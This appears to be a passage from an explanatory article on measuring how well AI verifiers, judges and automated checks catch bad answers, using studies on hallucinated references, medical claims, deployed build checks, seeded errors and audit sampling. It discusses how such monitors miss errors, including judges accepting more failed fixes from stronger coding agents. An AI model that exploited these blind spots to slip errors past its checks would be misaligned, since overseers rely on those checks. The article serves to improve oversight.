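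Those rates can also change over time. Kim and colleagues tested Opus in May and again in September 2026 with the same prompt and settings. Its false rejection rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and its catch rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%. At a 2% base rate, its precision would have fallen from about 18% to 11%. False rejections increase even more for papers published after a model's training data ends. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of valid references from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% of those in the main test.

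Verifiers that check an answer's claims against source texts have the same problem. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to answer 160 questions about heart disease and GPT-4.1 mini to check the claims against European guidelines. The study did this three times with each of four search methods, then audited all 606 rejections.

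| Reason for the rejection | Claims |
|---|---:|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The verifier was mistaken | 235 |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guidelines didn't contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the rejections caught a real error. A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verifier's verdicts. From these, the researchers estimated that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong.

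These counts imply a false rejection rate of only about 2%, yet most rejections were mistaken. They also imply that the verifier accepted about 61% of the bad claims. This false acceptance rate is very uncertain because the doctor found only five errors. Based on the study's confidence interval for wrong accepted claims, it could be anywhere from about 25% to 77%.

The 606 rejections also involved only 160 distinct claims, because many recurred across runs and search methods. Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier rejected by mistake, 15 became wrong when the system rewrote them.

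### Catching more bad references

Catching more bad references usually means flagging more valid ones too. For the conference with 10,000 references, switching from Gemini to Opus would catch 86 more bad references and add about 1,019 false flags. Reviewers would have to examine about 12 extra false flags for each additional bad reference caught. That may be worthwhile if a fabricated reference does serious harm and reviewers have time. But each flag is an accusation against a named author, so Kim and colleagues recommend using flags only to prompt a human review.

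Access to databases doesn't necessarily make a model's rejections more reliable. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per reference, it caught 96.7% of bad references instead of 83.7%, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of valid ones instead of 41.1%. If 2% of references were bad, its precision (the share of flagged references that are actually bad) would stay at about 4%. With bibtex-updater as a tool, Sonnet caught 99.0% of bad references instead of 78.1%, but it wrongly flagged 43.1% of valid ones instead of 12.7%. At the same 2% rate, its precision would fall from about 11% to 4.5%.

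The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. No database lists every paper, so real papers are often missing from at least one. Kim and colleagues tested simple rules with three databases to isolate this effect:

| Flag the reference if | Bad references caught | Valid references flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Most databases have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
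| All three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest flagging rule misses references to real papers with altered details, because the title still matches. To catch these, bibtex-updater also checks for contradictions, such as the wrong authors. Kim and colleagues then used a language model to check only the references that bibtex-updater couldn't decide. With Sonnet, the combination caught 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid ones. But if 2% of references were bad, only about 35% of the flags would be right. The test also favours the combination, because bibtex-updater is its first stage.

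### When is a reference fabricated?

Whether a flag is mistaken can depend on how a bad reference is defined. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types involve real papers cited inaccurately, such as with the wrong conference or some authors missing. These four types make up about 26% of the bad references.

Conferences disagree about which references count as hallucinated. ICML, a machine-learning conference, told its area chairs in 2026 to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, also included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, a conference on language processing, made hallucinated references grounds for rejecting a paper but did not define them.

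Kim and colleagues rescored 20 systems, counting flags on these four types as false accusations. Sixteen changed rank, including the leader. Each score is the correlation between a system's verdicts and the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The combination of bibtex-updater and Sonnet fell from 0.94 to 0.67 because it flagged 99% of references of these types. On its own, bibtex-updater flagged 60% of them, so it fell only from 0.74 to 0.69 and took first place.

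A narrower definition of a bad answer also lowers the base rate, so an even smaller share of flags are correct. In the cardiology audit, 47% of the verifier's rejections were correct, but the figure rises to 61% if the 87 claims that relied on another source or another version of the guidelines count as bad. A company should therefore decide what counts as a bad answer before it compares verifiers.

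### Thirteen checks in a deployed system

*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) examined a system that builds interactive software from users' requests. A language-model judge scores each build, and automated checks look for specific faults. Xu asked which of 13 checks could serve as hard gates, meaning checks that can block a release on their own. A suitable check has to flag broken builds more often than acceptable ones.

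A build counted as broken if the judge failed it or a user reported that it didn't work. It counted as acceptable if the judge passed it, the user published it and nobody complained. Checks that run the software used 235 broken and 315 acceptable builds. Checks that only read the code used 175 of each.

| Check | Broken builds flagged | Acceptable builds flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Script error | 26.8% | 4.8% |
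| Engine metadata | 32.6% | 16.0% |
| Version pinning | 16.6% | 8.6% |
| Manifest and page structure | 0% | 2.9% |
| Control reachability | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Interaction test | 21.3% | 23.2% |
| Import order | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| Manifest presence | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Error-hook order | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Editable schema | 99.4% | 100% |
| Document language | 0% | 0% |
| Blank frame A | 0% | 0% |
| Blank frame B | 0% | 0% |

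Only the first two checks clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones. Testing 13 checks at once makes a chance result more likely, and after Xu corrected for this, version pinning no longer showed a clear difference. The manifest and page structure check flagged only acceptable builds, but so few that this could be chance. Three checks flagged nearly everything, and three flagged nothing.

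Even the best check, script error, would produce mostly false alarms if only 10% of builds were broken. It would correctly flag 2.7% of all builds and wrongly flag 4.3%.

These results come from one system over a short period, and the labels are only a proxy for whether a build worked. The labels depended partly on the judge, so when a check flagged a real fault that the judge had missed, the flag could be counted as a false alarm unless a user complained. Users also had less time to report faults in the newest builds. A check can be good at finding its own kind of fault without separating working builds from broken ones, if that fault is rare or doesn't stop the software from working. Xu tested each check separately, so one that looks weak might still catch a rare fault that no other check covers.

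### A detector that missed every blank screen

A check that never flags anything may have had nothing to find, or may have missed what was there. Xu could test this for the blank-frame detector, which should flag builds that display an empty screen, because people had labelled screenshots of 239 builds and marked 90 as blank. The detector flagged none of the 90, so its catch rate is at most 3.3% with 95% confidence, by the exact binomial formula. It also flagged none of the other 149, so a report that listed only false alarms would make it look perfect.

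The detector samples a few points on the screen and flags the build only if they all have nearly the same colour. To see whether a looser threshold would work, Xu tested whether average brightness could identify blank screens. Blank screens were darker on average, but a randomly chosen blank screen was darker than a randomly chosen normal one only about 59% of the time. The best threshold caught 84% of blank screens but also flagged 66% of the others. The detector therefore needs to measure something other than average brightness.

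Xu doesn't report how many people labelled each screenshot or how often they agreed. But labelling mistakes could hardly explain why a detector missed all 90. Nobody had labelled the specific faults that the other 12 checks were meant to find. Planting such faults would be one way to test those checks.

### Skipped checks recorded as passes

Sometimes a check doesn't flag a bad answer because it never ran. In Xu's system, most checks that needed to run the software skipped a build if it seemed unsafe to test, and the system recorded every skip as a pass. Across four sets of builds, the checks skipped 144 of 895 broken builds (16%) and only 1 of 972 acceptable ones.

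This limits what such a check can catch, however good it is. If it skips a share *s* of broken builds and catches a share *c* of those it examines, its overall catch rate is

(1 − *s*)*c*

With *s* at 16%, even a perfect check would catch only 84% of broken builds. The script-error check observed the software as it loaded, so it ran on every build and avoided this limit.

Skips were a better warning than most of the checks. If the system had treated all 145 skips as rejections, 144 would have been right. If only 2% of builds were broken, about 76% would be right, although this estimate depends on a single skipped acceptable build. The four sets may also overlap, so the totals could include some builds more than once. But in each set, skips occurred on 15.6% to 16.6% of broken builds and at most 0.3% of acceptable ones.

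A company that counts skipped checks as passes could therefore conclude that its verifier rejects few answers because the answers are good, when the verifier is skipping many of the worst ones. Xu recommends recording whether each check flagged the build, ran without flagging it or didn't run. Allen and colleagues similarly use a separate "undefined" value when a judge times out or gives neither of the expected verdicts.

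The judge's records were also incomplete. Xu examined tens of thousands of builds the judge had scored and found that 32.5% of its rejections listed no issue. Some of those rejections may have been correct, but a reviewer would have to inspect each build from scratch to find out.

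## How can a verifier be tested when few answers deserve rejection?

A company can plant errors in good answers and count how many the verifier catches, or it can label a sample of real answers. Planting errors produces as many bad answers as the test needs, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own mistakes. Labelling real answers avoids that problem, but the sample has to include answers the verifier released.

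### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault that a tester puts into a good answer or its evidence. Suppose the handbook gives 16 weeks of parental leave and the answer repeats this correctly. Each of these changes has its own correct verdict:

| Change | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Remove the handbook page on leave | Insufficient evidence |
| Add a page that gives 12 weeks | Contradictory evidence |
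| Change "16" to "26" in the answer | Refuted |

The catch rate is the share of altered cases in which the verifier withholds the answer. The tester can also count how often the verifier gives the right reason for withholding, as long as no other page repeats the removed fact.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. Planting errors deliberately can quickly supply the 300 or so that the rule of three requires to show a miss rate below 1%, though the result covers only the kinds of error planted.

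The verifier also has to check the unaltered originals, because one that rejected everything would catch every seeded error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers copied records of an AI agent handling clinical tasks correctly and put one fault into each copy. For instance, they multiplied or divided a potassium dose by ten, or swapped in another patient's record number. The judges scored the originals, the faulty copies, and 60 copies with harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a number. An edit like that would have exposed the number-format fault in Gupta's verifier.

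A judge can sometimes catch a seeded error without doing the check that the test is meant to measure. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested whether judges read the reasoning in mathematics solutions or only look at the result. The researchers changed one number that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, between 40% and 70% of the way through a solution, and left the final answer correct. A judge that checked only the last step would miss the change. All three judges saw the same 720 solutions in every version, so none had an easier set.

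Wording and length can also reveal an error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert wrong answers into worked solutions, then discarded altered solutions that contained phrases such as "I made a mistake" or whose length had changed by more than 15%. On science questions from GPQA, only 54.6% of the altered solutions were within that length limit.

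The originals may already contain errors before any are planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors in which any other flag counted as a false alarm, even if it identified a real existing defect. Someone should therefore read the unexpected flags before counting them against the verifier.

### Are seeded errors too easy?

Some kinds of seeded error are far easier to catch than natural ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with the meaning of its source. The detectors caught bad answers made by swapping in answers to other questions, and they did so without rejecting any good answers. When the bad answers contained errors written by ChatGPT, the detectors rejected every good answer. Most of those errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that stayed close to the source, so good and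 bad answers had similar scores.

Seeded tests also fail to cover a model's most confident mistakes. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates errors that a model repeats every time it answers from errors that vary, and finds the repeated ones harder to detect. Suppose a tester changes 16 weeks of leave to 26, and the verifier checks the answer by asking the model again. The model will probably answer 16, so the verifier will catch the error. But if the model consistently answers 26, the same verifier will release the wrong answer. A high catch rate on seeded errors would then be a poor guide to how well the verifier catches repeated errors, which matter most.

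Some evidence does support training on seeded errors. Lin and colleagues report that the Qwen detector described in the previous section, which caught all 20 false peer reviews, had learned only from seeded errors. Its success also didn't depend on one model's way of writing errors. When other models wrote the test errors, F1 scores for deciding whether a review contained an error changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But 20 cases are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely, and the detector also flagged many good reviews.

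The safest design tests the same verifier on clean, seeded and natural cases, as *OptArgus* (2026) does for mathematical models of planning problems. Seeded cases can show which kinds of error a verifier misses. Natural cases better indicate how many errors it will miss in use, but they are harder to label in detail because one answer may contain several interacting errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector, so a result on one kind of error may not carry over to another.

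### VISTA's separate tests

Even a deliberate search may not turn up enough natural cases. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that checks each claim in a conversation against a document and earlier turns. It sorts unsupported claims into contradictions, claims that lack evidence, opinions and abstentions. The researchers had people label 888 claims from 140 conversations, 20 of which they chose because a model had predicted a contradiction and 20 because it had predicted an abstention. The labellers still found only 8 contradicted claims and 22 abstentions. Even if VISTA had caught all eight contradictions, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 31%.

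Lewis and colleagues therefore tested the two categories on other datasets. VISTA correctly classified 90.6% of 500 responses, half of which declined a request. For contradictions, they used 500 conversations, half of which included a turn that contradicted an earlier one.

| Model running VISTA | Contradictions caught | Caught with the full conversation in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 15.2% | 86.4% |
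| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.8% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.2% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 31.2% |

The main evaluation could hardly have revealed this weakness. VISTA normally compares claims one at a time. "My brother lives out of town" doesn't contradict "my brother lives in the city" if there are two brothers, but the rest of the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

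Neither of the separate datasets includes retrieved documents, so the results don't show how well VISTA would notice two handbook pages that disagree. The even split between contradictory and consistent cases also makes the flags look more reliable than they would be if contradictions were rare. When given the full conversation, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the consistent cases. If only 1% of turns contained a contradiction, about 6% of its flags would be right.

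### Auditing both sides of the decision

To measure the catch rate on real answers, a company has to label some of the answers the verifier released. Suppose a verifier has processed 10,000 answers, rejecting 200 and releasing 9,800. Staff label all the rejections and a random 500 of the releases.

| | Answers | Labelled | Bad among those labelled | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
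| Rejected | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Released | 9,800 | 500 | 1 | 19.6 |

The one bad release stands for 19.6, because the staff labelled one release in 19.6. The estimated catch rate is

80 / (80 + 19.6) ≈ 80%

This estimate rests on a single bad answer in a sample of 500. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of bad answers is 0.005% to 1.1%, or between 1 and 109 of the 9,800, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 99%. If the sample had contained no bad answers, the estimate would have been 100%, and with two it would have been 67%.

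Lawyers and patent searchers have the same problem when they estimate what share of the relevant documents a search has found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant and make the search look perfect. This gives people who evaluate their own system an incentive to use small samples. The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, or 25%, but the average estimate from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents is 31%.

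Labelling only the rejections would hide all of this. In the example, staff would learn that 120 of the 200 rejections were mistaken and might loosen the verifier. Suppose it then rejects only 50 answers, 45 of them bad. An audit of rejections would show that the share that are right had risen from 40% to 90%, but not that the catch rate had fallen from about 80% to 45%. It can't detect the 35 extra bad answers that now reach users.

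### Sampling the suspicious answers

A random sample spends most of its labels on answers that are plainly fine. The company can instead use the verifier's scores to divide the releases into groups and sample the suspicious ones more heavily. It then has to weight the results. If group *s* contains *N* answers and staff find *r* bad ones among the *n* they label,

estimated bad releases = Σₛ *Nₛrₛ*/*nₛ*

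Suppose 500 of the 9,800 released answers only just passed. Staff label 100 of these and find four bad ones, then label 400 of the other 9,300 and find none. Each borderline answer in the sample represents five borderline releases, so the estimate is 20 bad releases and the catch rate is again 80%. If all 500 labeled answers were weighted equally, the estimate would be 78 bad releases and a catch rate of 51%.

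Webber recommends an interval based on simulating the numbers of bad answers that could plausibly have produced the sample. This gives roughly 47% to 98% for the simple random sample and roughly 50% to 89% for the weighted sample, with the same number of labels. The lower end hardly changes because, even when 400 ordinary-looking answers contain no bad ones, there could still be dozens among 9,300. Splitting the labels evenly between the groups would have reduced the lower end to about 42%, so a company shouldn't put all its labeling effort into the answers it already suspects.

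Sampling by score can make the estimated catch rate more precise when there are more cases to find. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates this for a tool that looks for passages about topics such as wages in records of conversations with firms. Taking 60 passages from each of ten score bands, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the estimate from 3.4 percentage points to 1.4. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that poor scores make the method less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because people still decide which of the sampled items are bad.

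### Setting a threshold from good answers

A company with few bad answers usually has plenty of good ones, and those are enough to set a threshold. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, cap the share of valid solutions that a verifier rejects and then try to catch as many invalid ones as possible. They are concerned with research mathematics, where valid solutions are rare and experts don't have time to read all the invalid ones, but the same calculation applies when bad answers are rare.

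The OSVerify system has a language model look for possible errors in a whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. The model then judges each proposed error 16 times. A solution's score is the most votes any one error received, since a single serious error is enough to invalidate a proof. The comparison system asks the model 16 times whether the whole solution is wrong.

To set the threshold, Nie and colleagues scored 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. To limit false rejections to 5% with 90% confidence, the system may reject only solutions that score above the 99th-lowest of these scores. For a 10% limit, it uses the 95th-lowest. They applied these thresholds to solutions of other Putnam problems, using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model.

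| Limit | System | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions caught |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | Whole-solution votes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Whole-solution votes | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

At the 5% limit, the whole-solution method could never reject anything. At least two of the 100 valid solutions had received all 16 votes against them, so rejecting a new solution would have required 17 votes when only 16 were cast. Nie and colleagues' main comparison, 70.4% caught versus 38.4%, uses thresholds chosen on the test solutions, so the table is closer to what an operator would get.

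Good answers are enough to set the threshold, but measuring how many errors it catches requires bad ones. With 58 invalid solutions, OSVerify's catch rate at the 5% limit could be between about 65% and 87%. The Putnam test may also be too easy, because the valid solutions are official ones while language models wrote the invalid ones, so a verifier could partly be responding to style. On another set, where models wrote both kinds, OSVerify still did better, catching 84.7% against 69.2%, although here too the researchers chose the thresholds on the test set. When they rechecked that set's labels, they found that five of the 42 solutions labelled valid were invalid.

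OSVerify has also found natural errors. Using stronger models, it reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision. Nobody counted the mistakes OSVerify missed, so its catch rate on these papers is unknown.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Verifiers that don't work at all can still produce a high average catch rate. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a checking program for each of 222 tasks, such as changing a customer's order or fixing a bug. They ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, both valid and invalid. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

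In the detailed records of nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Averages can hide this pattern. Suppose 30 of 100 programs reject everything, while the other 70 accept 97% of valid solutions and catch 92% of invalid ones. On average, the programs accept 68% of valid solutions and catch 94% of invalid ones, which a verifier that is somewhat too strict on every task could also do. Repairing the 30 broken programs would help, but loosening a threshold wouldn't.

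One program checked an AI agent's work on a credit-card request and allowed only the tools on a list. The list left out a permitted tool that only looks up a customer's past disputes, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model that wrote the program had tested it on a solution of its own that didn't use this tool, and that solution never passed either.

Yin and colleagues score each model by the percentage of valid solutions it accepts plus the percentage of invalid ones it rejects, minus 100. A program that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The team also confirmed that the benchmark's test cases would expose such programs, as well as those that accept only one standard solution. Then they altered single checks in the reference programs to make sure that at least one test result changed. A company can similarly switch off one rule at a time in its own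 verifier. If no result changes, the test set doesn't exercise that rule.

A much simpler check would have exposed most of the failures. Before using a verifier on any topic, the company should confirm that the verifier releases at least one answer known to be good, and preferably several worded differently.

### Retesting after a model change

A verifier's error rates can change when the company upgrades the model that writes the answers, even if the verifier stays the same. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this with 35 AI coding agents that had each tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three language models judged the fixes, and software tests determined whether each fix worked. One of the judges, GPT-6 Sol, accepted from 2% to 69% of the failed fixes, depending on which agent had written them. When Li compared failed fixes for the same bug, all three judges tended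 to accept more of those from more capable agents, with an average correlation of 0.82. A later check with eight other agents on the same bugs found the same pattern.

This fits the earlier finding that judges catch fewer errors by stronger models, but it doesn't establish why. Li tested whether the agents' closing messages persuade the judges and found no detectable effect. The software tests are also imperfect labels. In a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but satisfied most of the judges, another model disagreed with the test results for 23%. Correcting for such disagreements barely changed the pattern.

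Reusing the old error rates can make matters worse. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and the verifier releases 90% of good ones and 60% of bad ones, or 75% overall. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share of good answers:

(0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 50%

Now the company installs a new model. Half of its answers are still good, but its bad ones are more convincing, and the verifier releases 70% of them. The overall release rate rises to 80%, and the old correction puts the share of good answers at (0.80 − 0.60)/0.30, or 67%. The correction has turned a 5-point rise in the release rate into an apparent 17-point rise in good answers, when the real share has not changed. In Li's comparisons of successive agent versions, correcting with the old version's rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

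Many companies monitor a judge by periodically having it rescore the same labelled answers. This can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it misses a new model's mistakes, because the old answers don't contain them. Switching to a new model also breaks the exchangeability between old and new answers that a calibrated threshold relies on.

Li recommends a paired audit instead. The company picks tasks at random, labels both versions' output on each, and estimates the difference from those labels. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can sharpen the estimate slightly. With 80 labelled tasks, they narrowed the interval from 14.9 points to 14.2. Detecting a small difference takes many labels. If two versions' results differ on a quarter of 300 tasks and their success rates are five points apart, a reliable test takes about 217 labelled tasks without the judge and 202 with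 a fairly informative one. Li treats 40 tasks as a rough minimum for any audit.

The same labels give the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates for each version, and Li advises publishing these next to the scores. When bad answers are rare, a company would again have to oversample suspicious answers to estimate the false acceptance rate with any precision.

### What an evaluation should report

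At a minimum, an evaluation should report the counts behind its percentages, an interval for each estimate, the base rate and the number of checks that didn't run. For the verifier with 10,000 answers, that would look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Answers by verdict | 9,800 released, 200 rejected, with insufficient and contradictory evidence counted separately |
| Answers labelled | All 200 rejections (80 bad) and a random 500 releases (1 bad) |
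| Base rate | 1.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.9%) |
| Catch rate | 80% (42% to 99%) |
| False rejection rate | 1.2% |
| Checks that didn't run | Number of timeouts, crashes and skips, and what happened to each answer |

The report should also give the unit of counting (claim, sentence or whole answer). Belikova and Rykov show that the same flagged phrase can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on which unit the labellers marked and how matches are scored.

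Checks that didn't run should be reported separately because they can distort a result in either direction. Yin and colleagues count missing verdicts in the total but give no credit for them, so a program can't raise its score by crashing on hard cases. They also had to drop 35 tasks from an existing benchmark because its software had counted skipped tests as passes.
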